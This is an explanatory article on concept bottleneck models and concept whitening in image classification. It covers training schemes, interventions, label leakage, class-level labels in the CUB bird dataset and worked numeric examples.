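# Concept bottleneck models: training neural networks to predict through human-named concepts

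## What a concept bottleneck model is

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that works in two steps. It first scores a list of properties that people named in advance, such as "striped chest" for a bird or "bone spur" for a knee x-ray, then computes its answer from those scores and nothing else. An ordinary image classifier goes from pixels to a label through layers of numbers that have no names. In a concept bottleneck model, one layer is narrow, and each number in it should stand for something a birdwatcher or a radiologist would recognise. The builders hope that users can look at that layer to see why the model gave its answer, and correct any number that is wrong. Much of the research examines whether the names on the layer describe the information that passes through it.

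Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its current name and most of its notation. A function g, the concept encoder, takes an input x (a photograph, say) and returns k numbers, one per concept. A second function f, the label predictor, takes those k numbers and returns the answer. The whole model is

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where the hat marks a prediction, as opposed to the true answer y. The k numbers between the two functions form the concept layer, or bottleneck. The defining restriction is that x affects the answer only by way of that layer, and the definition leaves the rest open. For birds, Koh and colleagues used a large pretrained image network as g and a single linear layer as f; for x-rays they gave f three layers.

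In this literature, a concept is any human-named property that an input can have, lack or show to some degree. Training requires examples labeled with both the true concept values c and the true answer y. Builders can fit g and f independently, in sequence or jointly. After training, the model takes only x as input.

### A forward pass in numbers

Suppose a model uses three concepts to distinguish bird species A from species B. The encoder is given a photograph and returns scores of 0.2 for "striped chest", 0.9 for "white throat" and 0.1 for "crested head". The linear label predictor multiplies each score by a weight, adds the products and a bias of −2, and passes the total t through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) to get the probability of species A.

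| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution | Contribution with "striped chest" set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.2 | +3 | +0.6 | +3.0 |
| White throat | 0.9 | +1 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Crested head | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Bias | | | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | | | −0.7 | +1.7 |
| Probability of A | | | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The model favours B. A person looks at the photograph, sees stripes on the chest, and overwrites 0.2 with 1. The encoder does not run again, but f does, and the probability of A rises from about 0.33 to about 0.85. Replacing a predicted concept value by hand and recomputing the answer is called an intervention. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) notes in its definition that the person may override any subset of the scores. With a linear predictor, a correction changes the total by the weight times the change in the score.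 Correcting the stripes adds 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, while raising "white throat" from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.1. A user could work out beforehand which correction matters.

An intervention changes a number inside the model and does not imply anything about causes in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, knee swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, so inducing swelling in a patient would not change the arthritis grade. Correcting the model's "swelling" score can still improve its estimate of the grade, because swelling and the grade are correlated.

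The scores in the table are soft concepts, continuous values that f receives as they are. A model with hard concepts passes on only 0 or 1. Rounding the example's scores gives 0, 1 and 0, for a total of −1 and a probability of 0.27, or 0.88 after the correction. Soft concepts are commonly either probabilities, as above, or logits, the unbounded log-odds corresponding to those probabilities (0.2 corresponds to a logit of about −1.39). *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) defines both forms. No finite logit means "certainly present", so a person correcting a logit has to pick some large number.

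Rounding can help because it discards information. Scores of 0.2 and 0.3 both mean "probably no stripes", but a label predictor can treat them differently, and training may cause the difference to encode something other than stripes. Information in the concept layer beyond what the true concept labels contain is called leakage.

Researchers measure a model's performance by its task accuracy, which is how often the final answer is right, and its concept accuracy, which is how often the concept scores match the true labels. For graded quantities such as arthritis severity, they report root-mean-square error (RMSE) instead, where lower is better.

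A model can also fail because its list of concepts is too short. If A and B differed only in eye colour, and none of the three concepts mentioned eyes, no label predictor could separate the species from true concept values. Such a list is called an incomplete concept set, and it limits how accurate a model can be if it uses only the information its concepts name. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) studies one way around this limit, a side channel, which lets information from the input reach the label predictor without passing through the named concepts. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that this extra path may carry its own version of "no stripes on the chest", in which case setting the named score to 1 corrects only part of the information the model is using.

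Each training image also needs a label for every concept, and adding these by hand is expensive. Many newer models therefore take their concept scores from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one method, in which a language model proposes the concepts and the concept layer learns to reproduce CLIP's image-to-text similarities.

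### From attributes to bottlenecks

Researchers were building models that predict named properties first before the term "concept bottleneck model" existed. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) tried to determine whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as "mustache", "round jaw" and "wearing hat", ran all of them on each face, and used a final classifier to compare the two lists of scores. This gave 83.62% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of uncontrolled photographs. They also suspected that some of what identifies a face has no short description, so they added classifiers for resemblance to the eyes, nose or mouth of particular reference people. Accuracy rose to 85.29%, the best result on the benchmark at the time. In today's terms, their concept set was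 incomplete, and they supplemented it with features that have no ordinary names.

In the same year, *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used a layer of attributes to recognise animals for which the system had no training photographs. The method used a table relating 50 kinds of animal to 85 attributes. A system that has learned to detect the attributes on some animals can identify a new one by matching the new animal's attribute scores to a row of the table.

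End-to-end networks then became more accurate. In *DeepFace*, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) trained a nine-layer network on four million face images labelled only by identity, and reached 97.35% on the benchmark where Kumar and colleagues had reached 85.29%. DeepFace also had vastly more data and a 3D alignment step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using named attributes. But the gap was large, and Koh and colleagues write that results like this created a perceived trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Bottlenecks on named concepts remained in use mainly in settings with very few training examples, where concepts shared between classes help most, and later in some specialised systems, including one for diagnosing retinal disease.

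Koh and colleagues revived the design for ordinary supervised learning. Their method resizes one layer of any end-to-end network to k units, one for each concept, and adds a training penalty when a unit's output differs from its concept label. They reported task accuracy close to that of unrestricted networks on x-rays and somewhat lower on birds. They also emphasized that a person can correct the concepts while using the model, which earlier work had left largely unexplored.

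### Knees, birds and class-level labels

Their two datasets became standard, and the details of both affect how one should read later results.

The first comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), an American study of people who have knee arthritis or are at risk of it. It contains 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one visit. The task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to rate severity. The concepts are 10 graded findings: bone spurs and hardened bone at four sites each, and narrowing of the joint space on two sides. Koh and colleagues began with 18 findings but dropped eight, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training data and the network could not learn them.

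OAI suits the method unusually well because radiologists assign the grade by looking at these same features. Except for joint space narrowing, however, the study recorded the features only for people who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues set the missing values to zero, so a zero partly reflects the grade itself. They also had to merge the two lowest grades because of the missing data, which left four levels.

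The second dataset is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, with 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph was marked for 312 yes-or-no attributes by a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds. The labels were noisy because workers judged attributes differently. For example, one might call a belly red where another would call it reddish-brown. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were marked "black wings", they gave every crow photograph that label. They then kept only the attributes that at least 10 species had after the vote, which left 112.

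As a result, every bird of a species has the same 112 concept labels, whatever its photograph shows. A crow is labelled as having visible black wings even if its wings are out of frame, and a female whose plumage differs from the majority's is labelled with the majority's colours. Researchers call these class-level labels. OAI has instance-level labels, so two knees with the same grade can have different findings. The earlier animal data of Lampert and colleagues, ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), also has class-level labels, with 85 attribute values for each of the 50 classes and none for the 30,475 individual images.

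Class-level labels can inflate a bottleneck model's concept accuracy because they make predicting the concepts almost the same task as predicting the species. A network that recognised the species from the shape of the head, for instance, could in effect look up that species' row of labels and score 100% on concept accuracy without detecting a beak or wing. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the class-level labels agree with the crowdworkers' original marks on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. In nearly two-thirds of the conflicts, the worker marked a concept as present and the species label listed it as absent. Koh and colleagues' models matched the class-level labels about 97% of the time, whereas a model that reported exactly what the workers marked would have matched them about 82% of the time.

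Worker error surely explains some of that difference, so a perfect observer might score well above 82%. But when Saralajew and colleagues kept only the marks workers were most certain about, agreement rose to just 84%. A model that reaches 97% is probably filling in hidden parts based on the species it predicts.

Class-level labels also inflate task accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the per-image concept marks alone, and the best one identified the correct species 37.5% of the time. Reported accuracies for widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. An image network can legitimately score above 37.5%, because its graded scores can capture real evidence that a yes-or-no mark misses, but the gap still needs explaining. Saralajew and colleagues found part of the explanation by building a model in which each concept score depends on a single small patch of the image. After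 training on class-level labels, the model's scores for body concepts peaked near the body in only 18% of cases, and the evidence came mostly from the head, which is the best clue to the species. With per-image labels, the scores peaked near the body in 46% of cases.

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, tested the same suspicion with 38,400 realistic generated images in which a familiar bird species has one attribute swapped, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A jointly trained bottleneck model with 96.9% concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs detected the new attribute in 34.3% of these images, and in 46% it still predicted the attribute that had been replaced. The best concept model they tested, a variant that represents each concept as a vector, detected the new attribute in 45.7% of the images. Human volunteers identified it 94.0% of the time.

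The low detection rates may reflect a bias towards answering "no", since most concepts are absent from most birds, as Bader and colleagues acknowledge. That bias cannot explain why models kept predicting the missing blue crown. Class-level labels are not the only cause either, because models trained on per-image labels detected the swapped attribute no more often. However the training photographs are labelled, blue crowns appear in them together with the rest of a blue jay.

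### Probing a finished network instead

Another way to connect a network with named concepts is to train it on the task alone and then fit a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict each concept from the network's internal activations. This requires no change to the network and doesn't reduce its accuracy. Koh and colleagues compared the two approaches, using linear probes, and found that bottleneck models predicted the concepts more accurately. On CUB, the probes got 9% of concept labels wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck. On OAI, the best probe had an RMSE of 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottleneck, and a correlation with the true findings of 0.72, against 0.84.

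The problem with class-level labels also affects the CUB result in that comparison, because both methods were predicting concept labels shared by a whole species. The OAI result doesn't have this problem, and it shows a gap in the same direction. A more flexible probe might have narrowed the gap.

Koh and colleagues' second objection was that even a perfectly accurate probe may find a concept the network doesn't use. For example, a probe might recover "narrow joint space" from the activations even though that information has no effect on the grade. To find out whether it has an effect, one would have to change that concept alone and see whether the grade changes, and a probe gives no clear way to do this. A network that predicts concepts and the answer side by side from shared layers has a similar problem. Overwriting its concept output doesn't change the answer, because the answer doesn't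 depend on that output.

A concept bottleneck model is built so that its answer depends on the concept scores. This dependence supports two promises, which Saralajew and colleagues call interpretability (the scores explain the answer) and intervenability (a person can correct the answer by correcting the scores). Both also require each score to measure the concept it is named after, which the architecture cannot guarantee. If the "curved beak" score actually tracks the species as a whole, the label predictor has learned to treat it as evidence about the species. When a person inspects the beak and sets the score to 1, the label predictor treats that fact about the beak as evidence about the species.

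## Training the concept layer

The first choice in training a concept bottleneck model is whether the label predictor f learns from the true concept labels or from the encoder's imperfect predictions of them. Koh and colleagues defined three training schemes. Below, L_Y is the penalty for a wrong answer, and L_C is the total penalty for wrong concept scores across all k concepts. Training minimises the sum of these penalties over the examples.

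| Scheme | What training minimises | Input to f in training | Input to f at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) to fit g; separately, L_Y(f(c), y) to fit f | True concept labels | Encoder's scores |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) to fit g; then, with g fixed, L_Y(f(g(x)), y) to fit f | Encoder's scores | Encoder's scores |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) to fit both at once | Encoder's scores, which shift as training goes on | Encoder's scores |

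Under independent training, f learns only from clean labels but then receives scores that are sometimes uncertain or wrong. If the encoder often misses crests, a sequentially trained f can learn to give "crested head" little weight, while an independently trained f gives it full weight. Corrections reverse the mismatch because they replace the encoder's scores with true values. On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues' independent model did slightly worse than the others without corrections, and best when they replaced all ten findings with the true ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes sequential training as a compromise in which f trains on the kind of input it will receive and the final answer doesn't influence the encoder, which leaves less room for leakage.

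In joint training, the task penalty also affects the encoder, and the weight λ determines how much the total loss rises when a concept score moves away from its label. Suppose a bird has no stripes and the encoder scores "striped chest" at 0.1. The usual penalty for a yes-or-no concept is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true value. Raising the score to 0.2 adds about 0.12 to L_C. With λ = 1, that change lowers the total loss only if it cuts L_Y by more than 0.12. With λ = 0.01, it only has to cut L_Y by more than 0.0012. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no effect, and the model is an ordinary network with one narrow layer. As λ becomes very large, the concept penalty alone determines the encoder, as in sequential training.

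Koh and colleagues searched for the λ that gave the highest task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high on held-out data. They chose 1 for OAI and 0.01 for CUB. Because λ multiplies a sum over concepts, the combined weight is 10 for OAI's ten concepts and 1.12 for CUB's 112, which is about a ninefold difference, compared with a hundredfold difference in λ. The datasets also use different penalties (squared error for the x-rays), so a λ that works for one is a poor guide to what will work for the other. When Koh and colleagues tried 0.01 on OAI, the scores no longer corresponded well to the findings, and replacing them with the true values made the predicted grade slightly less accurate.

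The benefit of joint training varies a good deal from task to task. On CUB, joint training had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training. On OAI, the joint and sequential models tied. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares the schemes on photographs of manufactured goods, some with defects. It reports that joint training performed about as well as independent training and was slightly better at identifying which images showed a defect.

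*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* more recently tested λ on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 143 concept labels from CLIP. Lowering λ from 3 to 0.1 raised task accuracy from 69.3% to 75.0% and reduced concept accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.1%. Corrections remained useful at the low setting, unlike on OAI. That may be because this model passes only 0s and 1s to f, and because its loss has a third term, L_Y(f(c), y), which also trains f on the true concept labels. This term adds the benefit of independent training while keeping joint training. When added to three different bottleneck models, it raised their average accuracy over a run of corrections by one to two points and left their uncorrected accuracy about the same.

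### What the encoder passes on

The next choice is the form of the scores, which matters for corrections. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that to correct a concept, a person has to know which internal value means "present", and a general network doesn't specify one. Bottleneck models fix this in advance by defining the concept's probability as the sigmoid of the number in its slot, so a large positive number means "present" and a large negative one means "absent".

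Koh and colleagues fed f the logits, the values before the sigmoid, in their sequential and joint classifiers. When they used probabilities instead in a joint CUB model, its error rose from 0.199 to 0.224. They suspected that the sigmoid makes optimisation harder, and its slope is consistent with that explanation. The gradient of the task penalty is multiplied by this slope, p(1 − p), before it reaches the encoder. The slope is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99, so the task penalty has little effect on the encoder when its predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

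Logits may also help because they preserve degrees of confidence. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 give a linear f almost the same input, but the corresponding logits are 4.6 and 6.9. That difference may reflect both real evidence about the concept and leakage.

Logits are harder to correct because someone has to choose the new number. Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's training logits if the concept was present, and to the 5th percentile if it was absent. This works badly for rare concepts. Their rarest CUB attributes belong to 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. If the encoder ranks the photographs perfectly, the 95th percentile falls on the border between birds that have the attribute and birds that lack it, so correcting the logit to "present" gives it only a borderline score. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz,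 Laguna and colleagues (2024) also point out that if the original logit was already beyond the percentile, the correction moves it the wrong way. The percentile rule is still used, for instance in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). With probabilities, a person can enter 0 or 1, and in Koh and colleagues' test, corrections worked better on the model that used probabilities.

Hard values make corrections simplest because f already works with 0s and 1s, but they complicate joint training. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the task penalty doesn't indicate how to adjust the encoder. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead drew a random 0 or 1 with the encoder's probability, and used a smooth approximation of that draw only to compute the training updates. At test time, they average f's answers over many draws. In the earlier bird example, with scores of 0.2, 0.9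 and 0.1, averaging over every combination gives species A a probability of 0.35, against 0.33 when f receives the probabilities and 0.27 when it receives rounded scores. Averaging keeps the encoder's uncertainty without giving f in-between values that it could learn to interpret in its own way.

In the comparisons in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, hard values reduce accuracy only slightly, by 0.3 points on CUB, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100.

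### What a reader can inspect in the label predictor

A linear f has one weight for each pair of concept and class, so a reader can list each concept's contribution to an answer, as in the earlier bird example. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* measures contributions against the average photograph, so absent concepts also appear in the list. For one rose-breasted grosbeak, the largest contributions came from the belly and breast *not* having a solid pattern. This breakdown is exact and easy to read for a single photograph, but the whole model is harder to read because 112 concepts and 200 species make 22,400 weights.

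With several layers, f can represent combinations of concepts, such as a crest that matters only on a blue bird. But no single weight then gives a concept's effect, so a reader can only change the scores and see how the answer changes. Koh and colleagues used three layers on the x-rays. They found that a linear f was about as accurate before corrections but benefited less from them, even though it is easier to read, and they could not explain why.

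Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, object that the label predictor is commonly a two-layer network, even though a bottleneck is meant to make the last step readable. They replaced the network with a decision tree over hard concepts, so a reader can follow any of the tree's predictions through at most eight yes-or-no questions. Eight questions lead to at most 256 endpoints, which is few for 200 species, so the tree doesn't have to classify every photograph. Photographs that reach a given endpoint go to an ordinary network if that network makes sufficiently fewer mistakes there. On CUB, the combination matched a soft bottleneck whose label predictor had 60,000 parameters, and the tree classified 57% of the photographs. For the other 43%, the concepts explain only why the photograph went to the network, which predicts the species directly from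 the image.

Rules are a middle option. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) describes a predictor in which each rule combines up to three conditions and adds or subtracts points for each class. A rule that is only partly true contributes part of its points. A reader can see both the conditions and the points, and this predictor was the best of the rule-based ones in five of six bottleneck settings. Most of its rules have a single condition, so much of it reads like a linear model with a few combinations added. In tests on tabular data, random rules with learned points were more accurate than every published rule learner of the same family. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from the points, which a reader who looks only at the conditions will miss.

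A builder can also decide in advance which concepts may influence which classes. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this for photographs of clothing by deleting the forbidden connections from the network. Among the concepts, only "tops" can then influence "T-shirt". But "pullover" and "shirt" also depend on "tops", so the model needs a side channel to tell the three classes apart. An explanation that cites only "tops" is therefore accurate but incomplete, since it omits whatever distinguishes a T-shirt from a shirt.

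### When one concept is evidence for another

Most bottleneck models treat the concepts as independent given the image. Once the model has processed a photograph, learning that the wings are black should not change its estimate of whether the body is dark, even if the two traits are related among birds in general. This assumption does no harm when the photograph shows both traits clearly, but it fails when the photograph is ambiguous, which is when someone is likely to make a correction.

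A bird against a bright sky may be black all over, or pale but in silhouette. The encoder gives "black wings" and "dark body" a probability of 0.5 each. If the two concepts are treated as independent, black wings with a pale body has a probability of 0.25, even though the bird must have both dark features or neither. If a person confirms the black wings, the standard model leaves "dark body" at 0.5.

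*Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) gives a theorem for the extra loss from scoring concepts separately instead of following the true graph of dependence between them. This extra loss equals the average conditional total correlation, which is the sum of the individual concepts' uncertainties minus the uncertainty of the whole set, all given the input. In the silhouette example, each concept alone carries one bit of uncertainty. The pair also carries one bit, because knowing either concept determines the other, so the extra loss is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

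Kalampalikis and colleagues let the builder specify the links between concepts by hand, and they make the probabilities of alternatives, such as tail colours, sum to one. This makes the assumptions visible, but someone has to know what the links are. Other designs learn the links from data. An autoregressive model, for example, predicts the concepts one at a time, each from the image and the concepts before it. This makes it slow, and in Vandenhirtz and colleagues' tests it took fifteen times as long as an ordinary bottleneck to process the test photographs.

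Their own stochastic bottleneck predicts all the logits together, as a multivariate normal distribution with a mean for each concept and a covariance for each pair. Under this distribution, correcting one logit shifts the mean of each other logit by the size of the correction times their covariance, divided by the variance of the corrected logit. The method sets the corrected logit to the most favourable value inside a 99% confidence region, which for a single concept means moving it 2.58 standard deviations. If both logits in the silhouette example start at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, confirming "black wings" moves the mean logit for "dark body" to 2.06, a probability of about 0.89. If both standard deviations are 2, with the same correlation, the probability rises to about 0.98.

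Vandenhirtz and colleagues tried both a single covariance matrix for the whole dataset and a separate one for each image. Readers can inspect the shared matrix to see which concepts go together, but separate matrices generally gave better accuracy. On CUB, separate matrices reached 69.9%, compared with 67.7% for a hard bottleneck that doesn't model dependence between concepts. Each matrix has an entry for every pair of concepts, so its size grows quadratically with the number of concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that with 900 concepts, the stochastic layer needs 104 million parameters, compared with about 231,000 for the ordinary hard layer.

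*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* extends the same idea to a side channel of unnamed variables. Its covariance also links these variables to the named concepts, so correcting "striped chest" also adjusts the unnamed variables that usually vary with stripes. Koh and colleagues worried that a side channel would keep its own uncorrected version of a concept. This method addresses that concern only to the extent that the model has learned the right correlations.

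In *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Xu, Qin and colleagues trained three networks to score the mismatch between image and class, image and concepts, and concepts and class. To make a prediction, the model searches for the concepts and class with the lowest total score, or energy. If someone corrects a concept, the model keeps it fixed and searches over the remaining concepts and the class. The network for image and class is a side channel, since it links the two without using the concepts. Corrections improved the model's class accuracy less than they improved an ordinary bottleneck's, which Xu and colleagues attributed to the ordinary model's stricter design.

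Xu and colleagues' main result was that their model got all 112 concepts right for 71.3% of CUB photographs, against 39.6% for the best rival. This is probably due in large part to CUB labeling concepts by species rather than by photograph. Their model was 97.3% accurate on single concepts, but it would get all 112 right only about 5% of the time if its errors were scattered at random. The errors must therefore cluster, as one would expect if the model sometimes mistakes the species and gets many labels wrong at once. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with separate labels for each image, they used eight concepts, and the model's lead over the best rival was much smaller, 47.8% against 47.3%.

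*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, from November 2026, attributes dependence between concepts to hidden groups. In its example, earrings and necklaces tend to appear together because some people are dressed up, but among dressed-up people, knowing that someone wears earrings doesn't help predict whether they wear a necklace. The model assigns each image a probability of belonging to each of K such groups and treats the concepts as independent within a group. When a concept is corrected, the model updates the group probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each by the probability of the corrected value in that group and then rescaling them to sum to one.

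In the silhouette example, suppose there are two equally likely groups. In the "dark bird" group, black wings and a dark body each have a probability of 0.9, and in the "pale bird" group each has a probability of 0.1. Confirming black wings changes the group probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, which raises the probability of a dark body from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This update doesn't require anyone to choose how much to change a logit. Correcting ten concepts on 512 images took one to three milliseconds, compared with roughly a second for the stochastic model.

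Nobody labels the groups, and they can include several species. One group on CUB held Brewer's blackbirds, a crow, a grackle and a groove-billed ani, which are all uniformly black. Task accuracy on CUB was 72.4%, compared with 69.9% for the stochastic model and 67.3% for a hard bottleneck in the same tests. After five corrections, these rose to 96.9%, 87.5% and 76.8%. Class-level labels surely help here too, because every confirmed attribute rules out whole species. But the model also led on CIFAR-10, where labels differ from image to image. Its accuracy there, averaged over a full run of corrections, was 84.5%, against 83.0% and 81.9%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the stochastic model lost accuracy after the first few corrections, which the paper attributes to large pushes from very uncertain concepts. Passing information between concepts could create a new route for leakage, and the paper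 tests for this separately.

### Equally accurate models that use different concepts

These choices still don't determine a single final model. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for bottleneck models that perform almost equally well for different reasons. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is within a small tolerance of a good reference model's, and is named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Feng and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.03, or about 1.5 percentage points each in task and concept accuracy. They then trained ten models together on a shared, frozen image network, adding a penalty for similar concept scores.

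They listed the ten most influential concepts in each model and counted the different concepts across the ten lists. If every model relied on the same concepts, the count would be 10. It was 63 on CUB and 59 on Animals with Attributes 2, a later version of the animal dataset with 85 attributes. The penalty pushes the models to differ, so these counts show how much variety is possible but overstate what a builder would normally see. Retraining from different random starting points without the penalty is a fairer guide to normal variety, and it gave 51 on CUB and 43 on Animals with Attributes 2.

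Six yes-or-no concepts are enough in principle to tell 50 animals apart, since they allow 64 combinations, so a list of 85 concepts offers many ways to do it. For the class "beaver", one model relied mainly on what beavers lack, such as stripes and flight, while another used their chewing teeth and small size. Both models predicted these concepts correctly. A concept layer can therefore be accurately named and still give a reader a misleading idea of the task, if the reader assumes that any good model would rely on the same concepts.

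Feng and colleagues see the variety among similarly accurate models as an opportunity. In a test on CelebA, they compared ten such models that predicted whether a person had wavy hair. The gap between younger and older people in how often a model recognised wavy hair ranged from 0.001 to 0.059, so a builder could pick the fairest model without losing accuracy. The researchers acknowledge the risk that a builder could instead pick the model with the most presentable explanation, and they suggest fixing the selection rule beforehand or reporting the whole set of models.

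### Which choice for which purpose

If people will correct many concepts per case, the natural starting point is independent training, or joint training with the extra term that trains f on true labels. Hard values suit this use because f already handles inputs like the corrected values. If people have time for only a few corrections and the concepts tend to occur together, it is worth adding a model of how the concepts depend on each other. The latent class version currently has the best results and needs the least computation to run.

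If nobody will correct the concept scores and accuracy matters most, joint training on logits is the better option, at least on CUB. However, its scores are also the least reliable measures of the concepts they are named after. A simple check is to replace them with true concept values on held-out examples. If accuracy falls, as it did for the x-ray model with λ = 0.01, f was using something other than the named concepts.

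For an audit, hard concepts with a linear predictor work when there are few classes. A decision tree works when reviewers need to follow individual decisions, provided they also know how often cases go to another network instead. Anyone publishing a model's reasons should first retrain it from several random starting points and report which concepts stay important.

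## Concept whitening, which aligns a layer's axes with concepts

A concept bottleneck narrows one layer to a single unit per concept. Concept whitening keeps the layer at its full width, often hundreds of units, and makes a few chosen units each respond to a named concept. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) proposes it as a replacement for batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each unit to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Concept whitening also removes the correlations between units, which batch normalisation leaves in place, and then rotates the layer's axes to align with the concepts.

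Concept whitening needs only example images of each concept, which can come from a separate dataset. The images for the main task need no concept labels, so the method takes less work to set up than the usual bottleneck.

### Centre, whiten, rotate

Think of a layer's d activations for one image as a point z in a space with one axis per unit. Let μ be the average of these points over the data and Σ their covariance matrix, which holds each unit's variance and each pair's covariance. The whitening step is

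ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

Subtracting μ centres the points on zero. Multiplying by W mixes and rescales the units so that every unit has variance 1 and every pair has correlation 0. Many matrices do this, and Chen and colleagues use W = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ, where the columns of D are the directions along which the points spread out and Λ holds the variance along each one. This W shrinks the cloud of points where it is long and stretches it where it is short.

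Whitened points stay whitened under any rotation, so the builder can still choose which way the axes face. Let m_j be the average whitened activation of the example images for concept j, and let q_1 to q_d be the new axes, which form the columns of a matrix Q. For k concepts, the method chooses Q to

maximise q_1·m_1 + … + q_k·m_k, subject to QᵀQ = I.

The constraint keeps every axis at length 1 and at right angles to the others. Without it, the sum could grow without limit as the axes got longer, and two concepts could share an axis. The module's output is Qᵀψ(z), and its first k numbers are the concept activations.

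Training alternates between the task and the rotation. On most batches, Q stays fixed while the network learns to classify its main images, and the module keeps running averages of μ and W. After every 20 batches, the network's other parameters stay fixed while Q is updated once to better align the axes with the concept examples. An ordinary gradient step would leave the axes not quite perpendicular, so Chen and colleagues use the Cayley transform, which always yields another orthogonal matrix. Because the concept examples are used only to update Q, they never train the layers before the module. In a jointly trained bottleneck, the concept penalty trains the encoder to detect each concept, whereas here the rotation can only align the axes with what the network has already learned from the task.

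In an image network, each unit produces a feature map, a grid of values showing how strongly the unit responds at each location. Whitening treats every location as a separate point, but the rotation uses one number per image. To get that number, Chen and colleagues take the largest value in each small patch of the map and average these values.

### Four images in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units with one value each, and the data consist of four images. The concepts are "airplane" and "bed", and each has one example.

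| Image | Raw | Centred | Whitened | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | (7, 5) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Bed | (4, 4) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Street | (3, 1) | (−2, −2) | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Lake | (6, 2) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

The raw units have means of 5 and 3. Each has a variance of 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. The centred points have variance 4 along the diagonal through the airplane and the street, and variance 1 along the other diagonal. W therefore halves distances along the first diagonal and leaves distances along the second unchanged, so its diagonal entries are 0.75 and its other entries are −0.25. The airplane's centred value is 2 on both units, so its whitened value on each is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.

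The correlation is now zero, but neither unit represents "airplane" yet, because the airplane activates both equally. Before rotation, the objective equals 1 + 1 = 2. Turning both axes by 45 degrees points the first at the airplane and the second at the bed, and raises the objective to its maximum of 2.83. The airplane now scores 1.41 on its own axis and 0 on the bed's.

### Accuracy and purity in the original experiments

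Chen and colleagues took four image networks already trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes such as bedrooms and airfields. In each run they replaced one batch normalisation layer with a concept whitening module and trained for one more pass over the data. The concepts were everyday objects cropped from images in MS COCO, a dataset with 80 kinds of labelled object. With three concepts at a time, top-1 accuracy fell from 53.6% to 53.3% for VGG16 and from 54.5% to 53.9% for ResNet18. It rose by 0.2 points for ResNet50 and DenseNet161. The choice of layer had little effect on accuracy, and going from three to nine concepts lowered it by less than half a point for ResNet18.

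Chen and colleagues checked the purity of the axes. They first measured the correlation between units, which fell to nearly zero, as expected, because whitening decorrelates the units. They then compared images of different concepts by the angle between their activations. Similarity between concepts, relative to similarity within a concept, averaged 0.94 in the standard network and 0.35 with whitening. A network with batch normalisation and an added penalty for misclassifying the concepts still averaged 0.85. They concluded that a layer can classify concepts well without separating them.

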